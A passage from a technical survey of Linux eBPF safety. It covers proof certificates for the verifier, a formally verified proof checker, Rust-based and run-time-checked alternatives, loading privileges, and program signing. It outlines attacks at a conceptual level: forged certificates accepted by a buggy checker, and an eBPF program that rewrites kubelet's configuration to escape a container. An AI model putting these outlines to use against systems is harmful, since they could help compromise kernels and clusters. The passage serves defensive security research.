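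Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference describe the method as lazy because it refines the verifier's record only when the verifier cannot continue, and only enough to let it continue.

Cai and Nagarakatte's Proof-Carrying BPF (2026) produces the same kind of certificate earlier, at compile time. The compiler runs a copy of the verifier, finds the checks that will fail, obtains the proofs and stores them in the program's file. The machine that loads the program then needs no solver. However, the compiler has to predict which conditions the kernel will produce, which is harder when users run many different kernels.

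| System | What finds the proof | When | What the kernel checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exoverifier | A verifier written in Lean, or a solver | Before loading | A proof in Lean's logic that the whole program is safe |
| VEP | A solver, with the programmer's annotations | When the programmer builds the program | The whole program against its annotations and proofs |
| BCF | The solver cvc5 | During loading, after a check fails | A proof for that check |
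| Proof-Carrying BPF | The solver cvc5 | When the programmer compiles the program | A proof for each check that would fail |

BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF add to the verifier rather than replace it, so they can reduce false rejections but not wrong acceptances. If the verifier wrongly accepts an access, no check fails, so the kernel never requests a proof.

### The stack-trace example

Cai and colleagues work through a program that records two stack traces, which are lists of the functions active at one moment. It stores both in a buffer of 800 bytes, the second directly after the first:

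```c
usize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data, 800, ...);
if (usize < 0)
    return 0;
ksize = bpf_get_stack(ctx, raw_data + usize, 800 - usize, ...);
```

The helper writes at most the number of bytes given by its third argument and returns the number it wrote, or a negative error code. After the test, `usize` is between 0 and 800. The second trace starts at byte `usize` and can take up at most 800 − `usize` bytes, so it always ends by byte 800.

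The verifier calculates the start and the length separately. Each is in [0, 800], so it computes a range of [0, 1600] for the end and rejects the program because 1,600 is more than 800. Zones would not help, because they limit the difference between two variables and this program depends on a sum.

With a certificate, the verifier can keep the exact expression. Let *u* stand for `usize`, and let *o* be the starting offset as the verifier calculates it. The 32-bit *u* first becomes a 64-bit number because the program adds it to a pointer, and the verifier then takes the lower 32 bits for its check. The end of the second trace is

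*t* = *o* + (800 − *u*)

The condition that the solver has to refute is

(0 ≤ *u* ≤ 800) and (*t* > 800)

The solver's proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes. In outline, it goes like this:

| Part of the proof | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Remove the conversions to 64 bits and back | *o* = *u* |
| Write the subtraction as an addition | 800 − *u* = 800 + (−*u*) |
| Substitute both results into *t* | *t* = *u* + (800 + (−*u*)) |
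| Cancel *u* and −*u* | *t* = 800 |
| Compare 800 with 800 | *t* > 800 is false |
| Take *t* > 800 from the condition | Contradiction |

Twenty of the 33 steps deal with the conversions in the first row. The kernel only has to check that each line follows from the earlier ones, not work out that *u* cancels out. If the check succeeds, the verifier can accept the second call.

### The size of BCF's certificates

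BCF is the system that accepted 403 of the 512 rejected programs described earlier. Its certificates ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the kernel checked the largest in less than about three seconds, not counting the time spent finding the proof in user space. In the previous section's sign-bit shift program, the faulty path has only a few instructions, but the proof that it can never run has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

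### Errors in the proof checker

BCF's checker has about 5,000 lines of C, and an error in it can be as serious as an error in the verifier. Cai and colleagues found 13 errors when they tried to prove the checker correct. One let proof steps through unchecked, six were in unsound rules, four came from missing checks on a rule's inputs, and two were memory errors. In 361 compiled programs from BCF's evaluation, 7.2% of proof steps were of the kind that the first error left unchecked. The proof for the stack-trace program contains one such step.

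One of the unsound rules replaces a comparison of two products with a formula that has no multiplication in it:

*y* · *a* < *x* · *a* becomes (*y* ≠ *x*) and (*a* ≠ 0) and (*y* < *x* exactly when *a* > 0)

This is correct for ordinary integers, because multiplying by a positive number preserves the order of *x* and *y*, and multiplying by a negative number reverses it. But machine arithmetic can wrap around. For example, with signed eight-bit numbers *y* = 64, *x* = 0 and *a* = 2, the product 64 · 2 wraps around to −128, which is less than 0, so the left side is true. The right side is false, because *a* is positive but 64 is not less than 0.

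The rule therefore lets a proof treat a true statement and a false one as equal, and so reach any conclusion. Cai and colleagues wrote a 13-step certificate that appears to refute every condition, even one that is always true. They loaded forged certificates into a kernel with BCF's checker, which accepted them. An attacker could use such a certificate to get an unsafe program past a failed check. The errors affect only kernels with BCF's patches, which limit the feature to privileged users.

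### A verified checker

Cai and colleagues replaced the checker with their own, Keel, which reads the same certificates. They first wrote it as a mathematical function in Lean and proved that it accepts a certificate only if the condition can never be true. The proof shows that, after every step, everything the checker has concluded follows from the condition. A certificate must end with the conclusion "false", and if "false" follows from the condition, no values can satisfy it.

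The kernel cannot run Lean code, so the researchers also wrote the checker in a small subset of C that they defined in Lean. They proved that this version accepts only what the mathematical version accepts, makes no invalid memory accesses, and frees all the memory it allocates, even when the kernel runs out of memory partway through. A short program then prints it as about 6,600 lines of ordinary C.

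A small certificate could still slow down the kernel if its steps built huge formulas. Keel therefore starts with time and memory budgets proportional to its input size. It deducts from them before any operation whose time or memory use depends on the input, and rejects the certificate if either budget runs out. Cai and colleagues proved that this keeps time and memory use linear in the input size. None of the valid certificates in their tests exhausted a budget.

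In tests on 1,588 compiled programs, Linux 6.19-rc1 loaded the same 1,226 with Keel as with BCF's checker. Outside the kernel, Keel accepted every valid certificate that BCF's checker accepted and 16 more. It rejected the forged certificates, and 64 million altered certificates did not make it crash, hang or leak memory. Keel was 1.3 times faster in total. Most certificates took 12 to 13 microseconds with either checker, but on the slowest 1.4% the median was 55 microseconds with Keel and 110 with BCF's checker. Keel stores each formula only once, so it can test whether two formulas are equal by comparing their positions. It used somewhat more memory, peaking at 9.54 megabytes on the largest certificate compared with 8.48 for BCF's checker.

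The researchers developed the proofs with help from the AI tools Claude Code and Gemini 4 Argon. They did not have to trust the tools' reasoning, because Lean checks every proof.

The guarantee still depends on Lean's model of machine arithmetic, the researchers' definition of their C subset, their descriptions of seven kernel functions, the program that prints the C code, and the C compiler. It also depends on the verifier, which writes the condition. BCF's first set of patches changes nearly 1,400 lines of the verifier's main file, largely to produce these conditions. If that code left out a case in which the program is unsafe, the solver could supply a valid proof of the wrong condition, and Keel would correctly accept it.

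### The maintainers' questions

In his first reply, which he said was not yet a review, Starovoitov asked which gaps caused the rejections (see the previous section). Sun explained that removing duplicates had reduced the full collection from 1,588 files to 512.

Sun also gave examples that small changes would not easily fix. In one, a program copies R8 into R1, clears the upper half of R1 and continues only if R1 is at most 499. It later keeps the lowest nine bits of R8 and uses the result as an index into a map value of 501 bytes. The index cannot exceed 499, but the verifier no longer links R1 to the lower half of R8, so it computes a maximum index of 511 and rejects the program.

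In another example, a program checks that a number between 0 and 255 is not 6, and later tests whether a copy of it is 6. The verifier has no record that 6 is impossible, so it follows a path that no run can take. Sun noted that the verifier could record such facts by splitting the state in two, but it would then have more states to explore.

Sun argued mainly that the checker is easier to maintain than the verifier. Additions to the verifier's state interact with much of its existing code, whereas developers can add or review one of the checker's 50 rules without understanding the others. The 13 errors in BCF's checker weaken this argument, since several were in individual rules. But the work on Keel supports part of it. Cai and colleagues could prove each rule separately, and adding 13 new rewrite rules took a median of 35 lines of Lean per rule and no changes to the checker's C functions.

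Sun suggested that certificates could eventually simplify the verifier too. User space would supply the possible states at the start of each block of code, and the kernel would check each block once against them. The verifier would no longer need liveness or precision marks, which have caused some of its pruning errors.

### Who maintains the safety policy

*Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) describes an early prototype that finds safety proofs outside the kernel. Its certificates contain loop invariants and relations between values, such as the distance between a packet pointer and the packet's end. The kernel confirms that an invariant holds when the loop starts, that each iteration preserves it, and that it is strong enough to justify every memory access. The kernel does not have to find the invariant or simulate the loop repeatedly. Fink reports promising early results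 on larger programs, but the prototype supports only a subset of eBPF.

A checker that replaces the verifier also needs a complete policy for what counts as safe. For Linux, most of that policy exists only in the verifier's C code and the annotations on helpers and kfuncs. A separate policy would have to cover every instruction, program type, kernel function and resource, and change whenever any of them did. VEP already includes handwritten specifications for most helpers, based on eBPF's documentation. If a specification permits an argument that the helper can't handle, a program can have a valid proof and still crash the kernel.

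BCF and Proof-Carrying BPF avoid most of this work because the verifier still sets the policy. Fink treats the format and maintenance of a shared policy as an open research question, and asked kernel developers whether they could maintain one.

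## Could a safe language or run-time checks replace the verifier?

Certificates move the search for a proof out of the kernel, but every risky access still needs a proof before the program can run. Rex, which Jia and colleagues built after their study of false rejections, drops the verifier. Programmers write extensions in Rust, whose compiler prevents most memory errors, and the kernel enforces the remaining rules while the program runs. Other systems keep the verifier and add run-time checks in case it makes a mistake or can't find a proof.

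### How Rex replaces the verifier

The Rust compiler tracks which part of a program owns each object and how long references to it stay valid. It rejects programs that could use an object after freeing it, and adds a bounds check to an array access if it can't prove the index is in range. Programmers can get around these rules in blocks marked `unsafe`, so Rex forbids such blocks in extensions. It also forbids a few features that Rust allows outside `unsafe` blocks, such as `core::mem::forget`, which discards an object without running its clean-up code and could leave a lock held.

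In the original proposal by Jia, Sahu and colleagues (2023), a trusted compiler signs each program it has checked, and the kernel checks only the signature. The compiler produces machine code directly, so Rex needs no JIT compiler.

Extensions still have to call C functions in the kernel, which the Rust compiler cannot check. Rex therefore provides a library called the kernel crate, which wraps eBPF's helpers in Rust types. The crate has about 3,500 lines of code, 360 of them `unsafe`. In an example from the 2023 proposal, the helper `bpf_task_storage_get` mishandled null pointers. A wrapper can prevent this by requiring a Rust reference, which is never null.

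Rex replaces each of the verifier's main guarantees:

| Guarantee | What provides it in Rex |
|---|---|
| Programs access only permitted memory | Rust's type system, with run-time bounds checks on data of variable length |
| Programs treat data as the correct type | The compiler, which lets programs reinterpret packet bytes only as numbers or structures of numbers |
| Programs release locks and references | Wrapper objects that release them automatically, and a run-time record for use after a failure |
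| No undefined behaviour | The ban on `unsafe` code, with run-time checks for integer errors |
| No stack overflow | A calculation by the compiler, or a check before each call |
| Every run ends | A timer |

Rex presents the packet as a slice (a pointer and a length), and the compiler adds bounds checks, so programs do not have to include their own. If an index is out of range, the program panics, which is Rust's term for stopping on an error.

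A program may hold a lock when it panics. Ordinary Rust programs then run the clean-up code of every object on the stack, but an extension's clean-up code might fail too, so Rex records each lock or reference that the program gets from a helper. After a panic, trusted code releases everything in the record, restores the stack pointer saved before the program started, and returns an error code to the kernel. Rex then removes the extension, its maps and any other extensions that share those maps, because the data in the maps may be inconsistent.

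The timer uses the same exit. It interrupts each processor periodically and checks how long the current extension has been running. If the extension has exceeded the limit, the timer changes the saved instruction address so that the extension resumes in the panic handler. If the extension is inside a helper, Rex waits for the helper to return, since stopping it midway could leave kernel data half updated. An extension stuck waiting for a lock would never return, so Rex allows only one lock at a time. The timer cannot stop extensions that run inside hardware interrupts, and Jia and colleagues leave those to eBPF.

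To enforce the stack limit, the compiler adds up the stack use of all functions if the program has no recursive or indirect calls. Otherwise, it inserts a check before each call, and the program panics if it has used more than half of its dedicated 32-kilobyte stack. The other half is for helpers and clean-up.

### Rex's performance

To test Rex, Jia and colleagues rewrote BMC, the Memcached cache that its developers had to split into seven eBPF programs. They also measured individual operations with small test programs:

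| Measurement | eBPF | Rex |
|---|---|---|
| BMC source code | 513 lines of C | 326 lines of Rust |
| BMC requests per second on eight cores | 1.92 million | 1.98 million |
| Running an empty program | 42.1 ns | 42.6 ns |
| Taking and releasing a spin lock | 130.4 ns | 183.1 ns |

Memcached without either extension handled 365,000 requests per second. Rex's BMC was slightly faster than the eBPF version partly because it had no tail calls and did not pass data between programs through maps, which saved more time than the bounds checks added. Map lookups took a few nanoseconds longer in Rex, and locks took about 50 nanoseconds longer because Rex has to record them.

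The results show that run-time checks need not slow down a demanding program, but they come from one application that Rex's own developers rewrote. The line counts are for programs that differ in language as well as safety system. Jia and colleagues also argue from Rex's design that none of the 72 workarounds in their study would be necessary in Rex, but they did not rewrite those programs. Rex supports five eBPF program types, and users have to rebuild extensions for each kernel because data structures differ between versions.

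### Trusting the Rust compiler

The main objection to Rex is that it replaces the verifier with a larger body of trusted code. In *SafeBPF*, Lim and Han (2024) put the Rust ecosystem at about 1.6 million lines of code, compared with about 22,000 for the verifier. They argue that the 2023 proposal only shifts the problem to the Rust tools, which have also had vulnerabilities. The kernel could no longer check a program independently, so it would have to rely on whoever signed it.

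Jia and colleagues acknowledge that the compiler is larger than the verifier. They consider the risk acceptable because Rex, like eBPF in practice, assumes that a trusted administrator loads the programs, and is meant to catch mistakes rather than attacks. They also point to work on testing and verifying the Rust compiler, and note that users can update a compiler more easily than a kernel.

This is a reasonable answer for honest programmers, who would hit a compiler bug only by accident, but a much weaker one for hostile programmers, who can search for a bug and write a program to exploit it. In *Rex and its integration with Rust-for-Linux* (December 2025), Williams, Jia and colleagues asked kernel developers whether their trust in the Rust tools made sense and how to make the tools more trustworthy.

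Gerhorst, who suggested PREVAIL as a second check on Linux, also proposed a safe Rust compiler for that role. The verifier would still check the eBPF bytecode that the compiler produced, so it would still reject some safe programs. Jia and colleagues say that the Rust version of BMC, for example, would fail verification if compiled to eBPF.

### Confining memory accesses

Run-time checks can also protect the kernel from a program that the verifier has wrongly accepted. Lim and Han's SafeBPF puts a program's stack, context and maps into separate memory regions and prevents the program from accessing any other memory. The software version uses address masking, a form of software fault isolation. Before each load or store, it clears the upper bits of the address and replaces them with those of the permitted region.

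For a region of 2,048 bytes starting at hexadecimal address DEADB800, an attempt to access DEAF1234 goes like this:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Original address | DEAF1234 |
| AND with 7FF, which keeps the lowest 11 bits | 234 |
| OR with DEADB800, the start of the region | DEADBA34 |

The new address is inside the region, whatever the original was. The program continues with the wrong data, but it cannot damage the kernel through that access.

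SafeBPF's other version uses Arm's Memory Tagging Extension, which stores a four-bit tag for every 16 bytes of memory and another in each pointer. The processor compares the tags on each access and raises an exception if they differ. SafeBPF then deliberately crashes the kernel, which prevents the attacker from reading or changing kernel memory but takes the machine down.

Both versions copy the context fields that a program needs into its region and copy any changes back afterwards. This copying adds more overhead than the access checks. With memory tags, SafeBPF slowed web servers by 0–4% and network tests by 0–7%. The worst web-server slowdown was 12%, with 80 programs attached. Address masking gave similar results on web servers. Lim and Han simulated the overhead of the tags because suitable processors were not widely available, and they expect real hardware to be faster.

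Other systems use different hardware features or rely on software. MOAT, by Huang and colleagues, uses Intel's memory protection keys to separate eBPF programs from the kernel and gives each program its own address space. HIVE puts eBPF data in a separate space on Arm processors and enforces the boundary with features such as pointer authentication. SandBPF uses software to restrict both jumps and memory accesses. It slowed web servers by up to 10%.

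SafeBPF blocked all seven published exploits that Lim and Han tried. But confinement does not replace the verifier, because programs also affect the kernel through helpers. A program can stay within its own memory and still pass a helper a bad pointer, or cause the kernel to use an object after freeing it. So SafeBPF still relies on the verifier to check the types of helper arguments.

### WebAssembly in the kernel

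WebAssembly is a bytecode that browsers use to run untrusted code from web pages. It confines each program to its own memory with run-time checks. According to Edge, Starovoitov said in 2023 that a sandbox has to run arbitrary code without knowing its purpose, and that the checks make it slower. Starovoitov said eBPF needs almost no such checks because the verifier has examined a program whose purpose is known, but still saw room for both in Linux and told developers who wanted WebAssembly there to "bring it in".

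In *kSFS* (2026), Peng and Fonseca describe a research system for file systems that uses a WebAssembly runtime instead of eBPF and its verifier. They ruled out eBPF because it limits program size, loops and data structures. They ported an existing runtime but had to redesign parts of it for the kernel. In an ordinary process, for example, the runtime can let an invalid memory access trigger a fault and then handle the signal from the operating system. The kernel has no equivalent for its own code, and it cannot simply kill a program that loops forever.

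File systems also need a safe way to communicate with the rest of the kernel. kSFS uses Linux's existing protocol for file systems that run as ordinary processes. Under this protocol, the kernel treats everything it receives as untrusted. Peng and Fonseca ported existing NTFS and exFAT file systems, changing fewer than 300 lines in each. With 64 threads reading at random, the exFAT version was 31 times as fast as the same file system running as a process and 23% slower than Linux's own exFAT file system. In tests with real applications, the NTFS version was 0–52% slower than Linux's.

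That overhead may be acceptable for a file system that would otherwise run as a slow separate process. Huang and colleagues consider WebAssembly's checks impractical for eBPF programs that have to respond very quickly.

### Combining proofs with run-time checks

A system can avoid many run-time checks by adding them only where they are useful. *Fast, Flexible, and Practical Kernel Extensions* (Dwivedi, Iyer and Kashyap, 2024) presents KFlex, which divides safety checking according to who owns the memory. The verifier still checks how a program uses kernel functions and objects. The program's own data lives in a separate heap, where the only requirement is that accesses stay inside it. Programmers can therefore build lists and trees there without proving anything about their structure.

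KFlex uses the verifier's ranges to find heap accesses that are certain to stay in bounds, and adds checks to the others. If the verifier cannot show that a loop ends, KFlex adds points where the kernel can stop the program. The verifier works out in advance which locks and references the program will hold at each point, so KFlex, unlike Rex, doesn't have to record them while the program runs.

BMC can answer only read requests, but a KFlex version of Memcached also handled writes and outperformed BMC by up to 2.83 times. A KFlex version of the Redis database had 1.65 times the throughput of ordinary Redis. These gains come from moving more work into the kernel, so they do not measure the run-time overhead of the checks. Linux has adopted several of KFlex's mechanisms.

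Sun and Su (2025), in *Approximation Enforced Execution of Untrusted Linux Kernel Extensions*, use run-time checks to test the verifier's conclusions. Their system compares a register's actual value with the range the verifier calculated for it and stops the program if the value is outside that range. The kernel no longer has to trust the complicated code that calculates the ranges, only the simpler code that decides whether an access within those ranges is safe. The prototype, which covers out-of-bounds accesses, reduced the amount of trusted code by a factor of 4.5, slowed programs by 1.2% on average and made them 4.8% larger.

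At the 2026 BPF summit, Starovoitov proposed reducing false rejections by having the verifier accept ordinary Rust programs and rely on a run-time check wherever it could not prove an operation safe. This could help programs that access packet data through slices. A slice stores its length as an ordinary number, so the verifier cannot infer where the packet ends when a program compares an index with that length. Unlike Rex, this approach would not require the kernel to trust the Rust compiler, because the verifier would still examine the bytecode.

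Linux already handles some safety problems at run time, using mechanisms such as the hidden counter in `may_goto` and the table entries that let a program continue after a bad read. A general system of run-time checks would also need to respond safely when a check fails, which includes releasing any resources the program holds at that point.

### When each approach fails

| Approach | When an unsafe operation is caught | Reported run-time cost | What the kernel must trust, besides its own functions |
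|---|---|---|---|
| Linux verifier | When the program loads | Almost none | The verifier and the JIT compiler |
| Rex | During compilation or a run | None overall for BMC; about 50 ns per lock | The Rust compiler, kernel crate and run-time layer |
| SafeBPF | When the program loads or during a run | 0–4% on web servers | The confinement code, and the verifier for helper calls |
| Sun and Su's system | When the program loads or during a run | 1.2% on average | The verifier's safety checks and the code that enforces its ranges |
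| kSFS | During a run | 0–52% for NTFS compared with Linux's own version | The WebAssembly compiler and runtime, and the kSFS driver |

The overheads come from different workloads, so they are not a basis for ranking the systems. *Exploring Static and Dynamic Safety for Safe, Expressive, and Fast Kernel Extensions*, a 2026 thesis from Virginia Tech, compares Rex with a version of eBPF that can terminate programs while they run. It finds that both improve on the original eBPF but make different trade-offs between safety, speed and expressiveness.

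Load-time rejections rarely affect programs already in use, although the Cilium outage was an exception. A run-time check may fail months after the program loads, on an input that nobody tested. For example, if a Rex extension that blocks forbidden connections panics, Rex removes it to protect the kernel, and the connections are no longer blocked.

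## Who may load eBPF programs, and what does a signature add?

Rex assumes that a trusted administrator loads every extension. For several years, however, Linux let any user load some kinds of eBPF program and relied on the verifier to keep them safe.

### From every user to administrators

When eBPF arrived in 2014, loading a program required administrative rights. In October 2015, Starovoitov let ordinary users load programs too, but only packet filters on sockets, and the verifier applied extra rules to their programs to keep kernel addresses from leaking. The same patches added a switch, `kernel.unprivileged_bpf_disabled`, that let an administrator withdraw the permission until the next reboot.

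Linux divides root's powers into capabilities. Most eBPF features beyond packet filtering used to require `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, which was too broad because it also lets a process mount file systems and do much else. In 2020 the developers added `CAP_BPF`, a separate capability for loading eBPF programs. According to *KrakenGuard* (Patel, Buhl-Nielsen and colleagues, 2026), network hooks also require `CAP_NET_ADMIN`, and tracing also requires `CAP_PERFMON`. A monitoring service can therefore run without the rest of root's powers.

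In 2021 a change for Linux 5.16 turned unprivileged loading off by default. Its description gave two reasons. Unprivileged programs could help an attacker set up speculative attacks on processors without adequate defences, and many distributions had already turned the feature off. The switch now has three settings:

| Value | Who may load programs | Can an administrator change it without a reboot? |
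|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any user, for a few program types | Yes |
| 1 | Only users with the necessary capabilities | No |
| 2 | Only users with the necessary capabilities | Yes |

The default is 2, unless whoever builds the kernel chooses otherwise.

### How far distributions and maintainers trust the verifier

Debian, Ubuntu, SUSE and Red Hat turn off unprivileged loading by default. Android is stricter and accepts only programs that are part of the signed software it checks at startup.

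On 31 December 2025, the Google engineer Maciej Żenczykowski (2025) proposed going further by adding a switch that would block all program loading, even by root, until the next reboot. An Android device could load its programs at startup and then set the switch. Żenczykowski called the verifier "amazing but very complex" and pointed to repeated problems in it and in the JIT compiler. Starovoitov refused to add the switch because an existing switch already limits loading to users with `CAP_BPF`. Żenczykowski objected that the existing switch also stops unprivileged users from creating maps. Starovoitov replied that this was deliberate, because maps had contained bugs too.

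The maintainers no longer treat every verifier error as a security problem. A developer named Yun listed several verifier CVEs from 2020 to 2023 to argue for adding hardware isolation. According to LWN, Starovoitov answered, "None of them are security issues. They're just bugs." Yun still wanted a second barrier. Starovoitov's answer makes sense if everyone who can load a program already has full control of the machine. It is less convincing for a service that holds only `CAP_BPF`, because an attacker who takes over the service could use a verifier error to gain control of the whole kernel.

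Under the current defaults, the verifier therefore mainly protects against mistakes by trusted people. Untrusted users can still install kernel filters written for the original BPF, whose small language gives an attacker far fewer operations to exploit.

### The case for letting ordinary users back in

Patel and colleagues argue that the present rules are close to "all-or-nothing". A process without the required capabilities can't use eBPF at all, while one with `CAP_BPF` and `CAP_PERFMON` can trace every other process on the machine. A service that only needs to process its own packets has to obtain much broader rights than that. Restricting eBPF to privileged processes can therefore increase the damage when one of them is compromised.

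The restriction also slows packet processing. Cloud providers run many customers' containers on one machine, and the usual way to isolate a customer's XDP program is to attach it to the container's virtual network interface. Patel and colleagues ran a server that returns each packet to its sender. Its throughput was more than 40% lower on a virtual interface than on the machine's physical one.

A privileged service can use a BPF token to delegate some eBPF rights to a process that lacks them. The token can limit which types of program and map the process uses, but not which particular maps or parts of a packet it can access, so tokens suit processes that the administrator already trusts.

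These arguments show that unprivileged eBPF would be useful, but the reasons for turning it off remain. The barriers that Linux added in 2025 reduced the overhead of defending against speculative attacks, but new verifier bugs keep appearing. Restoring unprivileged access would require either much more confidence in the verifier or another layer of protection.

### How signing works

Even when only administrators can load programs, an organisation may want to know where each program came from. An attacker who becomes root could load one, or someone could alter a legitimate program's file on disk. A digital signature lets the kernel detect both:

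1. The developer's signing tool computes a hash of the program, a short value that changes if any byte of the program changes.
2. The tool uses the developer's private key to produce a signature for that hash.
3. The loading process gives the kernel the program, the signature and the number of a keyring, which is a set of keys the kernel can check against.
4. The kernel hashes the bytes it has received and uses the developer's public key to check that the signature matches.

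If the signature check fails, the kernel refuses to load the program. It loads unsigned programs as before, unless a security policy forbids that.

Signing eBPF programs is difficult because the kernel normally receives different bytes from the ones the developer built. For example, a field that a program reads may be 40 bytes into a kernel structure on one version of Linux and 48 bytes into it on another, so the library libbpf changes the offset in the program to match the running kernel. It also inserts the numbers of the program's maps, which the kernel assigns only when libbpf creates the maps, and prepares the program's global variables. *BPF signing*, in the Linux kernel documentation, explains that as a result, no fixed sequence of bytes can be both signed in advance and loaded directly.

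### The signed loader in Linux 6.18

The solution is to sign a program, called the loader, that makes these changes. The loader is also written in eBPF. It creates the maps, adjusts the real programs and submits them to the kernel. Its own instructions are the same on every machine. A separate map, the metadata map, holds the real programs and the data needed to adjust them.

Linux 6.18 (2025) introduced this scheme, written by KP Singh. Starovoitov (2025), in *BPF changes for 6.18*, called it a major feature that "took years to materialize". It worked as follows:

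1. The build tool hashed the metadata, put the hash into the loader's instructions and signed the loader.
2. On the target machine, a process filled the metadata map and froze it, so that no process could change it afterwards.
3. The kernel checked the loader's signature, asked its security modules whether to allow the load, and ran the verifier on the loader.
4. The loader ran and compared the metadata map's hash with the one in its instructions. If they differed, it stopped.
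5. Otherwise, it adjusted the real programs and loaded them. Each of them also had to pass the verifier.

If an attacker changed one byte of a real program, the hash in step 4 would not match. If the attacker also changed the hash in the loader, the signature check in step 3 would fail.

### Why security-module developers objected

A Linux security module (LSM), such as SELinux, enforces an administrator's policy. The kernel calls the module at fixed points called hooks, where it can refuse an operation. In Linux 6.18, the hook for loading came in step 3, before anything had checked the metadata. A module could therefore record that it had approved a properly signed loader, and the loader might then detect that the metadata was wrong and stop.

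Alden (2025), in *BPF signing LSM hook change rejected*, describes the resulting argument. Paul Moore, who maintains the security-module framework, wanted the kernel to finish all its checks before it called the hook, so that administrators could write policies based on the result. James Bottomley pointed out that the code that loads ordinary kernel modules is built into the kernel, whereas libbpf generates the eBPF loaders separately. Auditors also had to disassemble the loader and find the hash comparison to confirm that a signature protected the metadata.

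Singh replied that a trusted loader that checks a hash gives the same assurance as a signature over everything, and asked which policy needed more. An administrator could already refuse all unsigned programs. Starovoitov compared the loader to a self-extracting archive, where a signature on the archive is enough even though the archive later creates unsigned files.

Singh and Starovoitov were right that the hash would have prevented any altered program from running. The objection was about who performed the check and when, because the security module had to decide before it knew whether the contents were authentic.

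Blaise Boscaccy of Microsoft proposed several alternatives, including a security module named Hornet that checked the maps itself. The eBPF maintainers rejected his proposals. In May 2026, Moore (2026) complained in *Signed BPF + IPE Policies* that Singh and Starovoitov had not taken up the security developers' suggestions. In a discussion that June, Torvalds wrote that he saw no reason for Hornet to inspect eBPF maps.

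### The check moves to load time in Linux 7.3

Borkmann's patches settled the technical point in July 2026. Let *L* be the loader's instructions, *M* the metadata, *H* the hash function and ∥ the joining of two sequences of bytes. The two versions sign different things:

| Linux version | What the signature covers | What checks the metadata |
|---|---|---|
| 6.18 | *L*, which contains *H*(*M*) | The loader, when it runs |
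| 7.3 | *L* ∥ *M* | The kernel, before it calls the security hook |

The kernel now joins the loader's instructions to the frozen contents of the map and checks one signature for both. It rejects the load if the map is not frozen or if any other program could use the map. It also stops the signed loader from using a map that the signature doesn't cover, so nobody can substitute a different one after the check. A program that reaches the hook is either unsigned or fully authenticated.

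To make this possible, Borkmann moved the existing hook to after the signature check. Moore called this a security regression because SELinux could previously refuse a load before the kernel allocated a large amount of memory for it. Starovoitov (2026) denied that it was a regression. Borkmann (2026, *Verify signed loader metadata at load time*) says that in the final version, the verifier allocates at most about 90 kilobytes before calling the hook.

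Moore had proposed a separate hook for signatures. Borkmann argued that the older hook would then be useless for admitting only signed programs, because it would run before the signature was checked. A hook at the very end would run too late, because the kernel would already have verified and compiled a program it was about to refuse.

Linux 7.3 still doesn't require signatures. It records the result of the signature check and lets a security module decide whether to load the program. An example policy in the documentation accepts programs signed with the system's own keys, accepts other keys only if they are on a list, and logs every decision. No security module in the kernel source enforced such a policy when the documentation was written, so an administrator has to supply one, for example as an eBPF program. *shirudo*, by Fastabend, Borkmann and Mutsuzaki, describes a system that enforces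 such a policy from early in the boot process, even for root. The system uses signed eBPF programs to block attacks on known kernel flaws until a machine can install a proper fix.

### A valid signature and an accepted program

A signature identifies who signed a program and proves that nobody has changed it since. It is not evidence that the program is safe. If a trusted developer signs a program that is missing a bounds check, the signature is valid, but the verifier still rejects the program. In Rex and in eBPF for Windows, by contrast, a signature replaces the kernel's own check of the code.

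The verifier rejects certain operations no matter who wrote the program, but it doesn't check the program's purpose. A tracing program can read almost any kernel memory through `bpf_probe_read_kernel`, and the memory of ordinary processes through another helper. The verifier checks that the program has room for the copied data, but doesn't restrict whose data it copies. A program that collects passwords from every process can therefore pass verification, provided the user has the right to load it.

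Some programs that the verifier accepts can also take control of other software. Patel and colleagues describe an attack on kubelet, which manages containers on each machine in a Kubernetes cluster. The malicious program runs whenever a process finishes reading a file. When kubelet reads its configuration, the program uses one helper to overwrite the data in kubelet's memory and another to change the reported result of the read. Kubelet then treats the altered data as an administrator's instruction to start a container with extensive rights, which the attacker can use to escape to the host machine. Every step uses a documented feature, so the attack doesn't depend on a verifier error.

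A process with enough rights can also open maps that belong to other programs. For example, it could remove an address from a firewall's list of blocked machines or replace a program that the firewall calls.

Tomlin (2026) proposed in May that the kernel set a permanent mark when someone loads a program that can alter process memory or the results of kernel functions. The mark would help an investigator afterwards but would not stop the program. A signature policy can stop the program unless the attacker has a trusted key or a trusted developer signs the program by mistake.

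### Restricting individual programs with KrakenGuard

KrakenGuard, built by Patel and colleagues, checks whether a program does only what its owner is allowed to do. It runs outside the kernel as a privileged service. Ordinary processes send it their bytecode, and it loads a program only if every path through it complies with the administrator's policy. The verifier then checks the program as usual.

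KrakenGuard examines a program's paths through symbolic execution, which replaces the input with symbols, much as BCF does after a failed check. For example, a packet's port number might start as *p*. After a test for port 80, the analysis continues with *p* = 80 on one path and *p* ≠ 80 on the other. A solver then determines whether any input could break a rule. This works for most eBPF programs because developers write them to satisfy the verifier, which keeps the number of paths manageable.

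A policy can list the helpers and maps a program may use, the values it may return, and the packet bytes it may read or write. Rules can also depend on earlier actions, so a policy can forbid a program from sending a packet after it has read a map that holds secrets. A list of permitted helpers that left out the two dangerous ones was enough to stop the kubelet attack.

The researchers also tested the packet-returning server with two containers on one real network interface. Each program could change only the headers of packets addressed to its own container. It could not drop or redirect traffic or use any maps. KrakenGuard then compared the two programs and confirmed that they would never access the same packet. The whole analysis took 0.9 seconds, and the programs could run without the slower virtual interfaces.

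Larger programs took longer. Electrode, which the researchers tested alongside Katran, speeds up a protocol by which several servers agree on shared data:

| Analysis | Paths | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katran | 109 | 0.98 s | 92 MiB |
| Electrode, simpler program | 21 | 0.46 s | 93 MiB |
| Electrode, more complex program | 77 | 28.3 s | 218 MiB |
| Conflicts between Katran and the more complex program | 2,881 | 62.7 s | 256 MiB |

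This delay occurs only at load time, since KrakenGuard adds no checks to the running program. A minute may be acceptable for a load balancer that runs for weeks, but not for a tool an engineer starts during an emergency. For one program in the BMC cache, the analysis did not finish within several minutes. The program hashes part of each packet and branches on the result, which produces very large formulas for the solver. KrakenGuard rejects any program it can't finish analyzing within its time limit, so it adds false rejections of its own.

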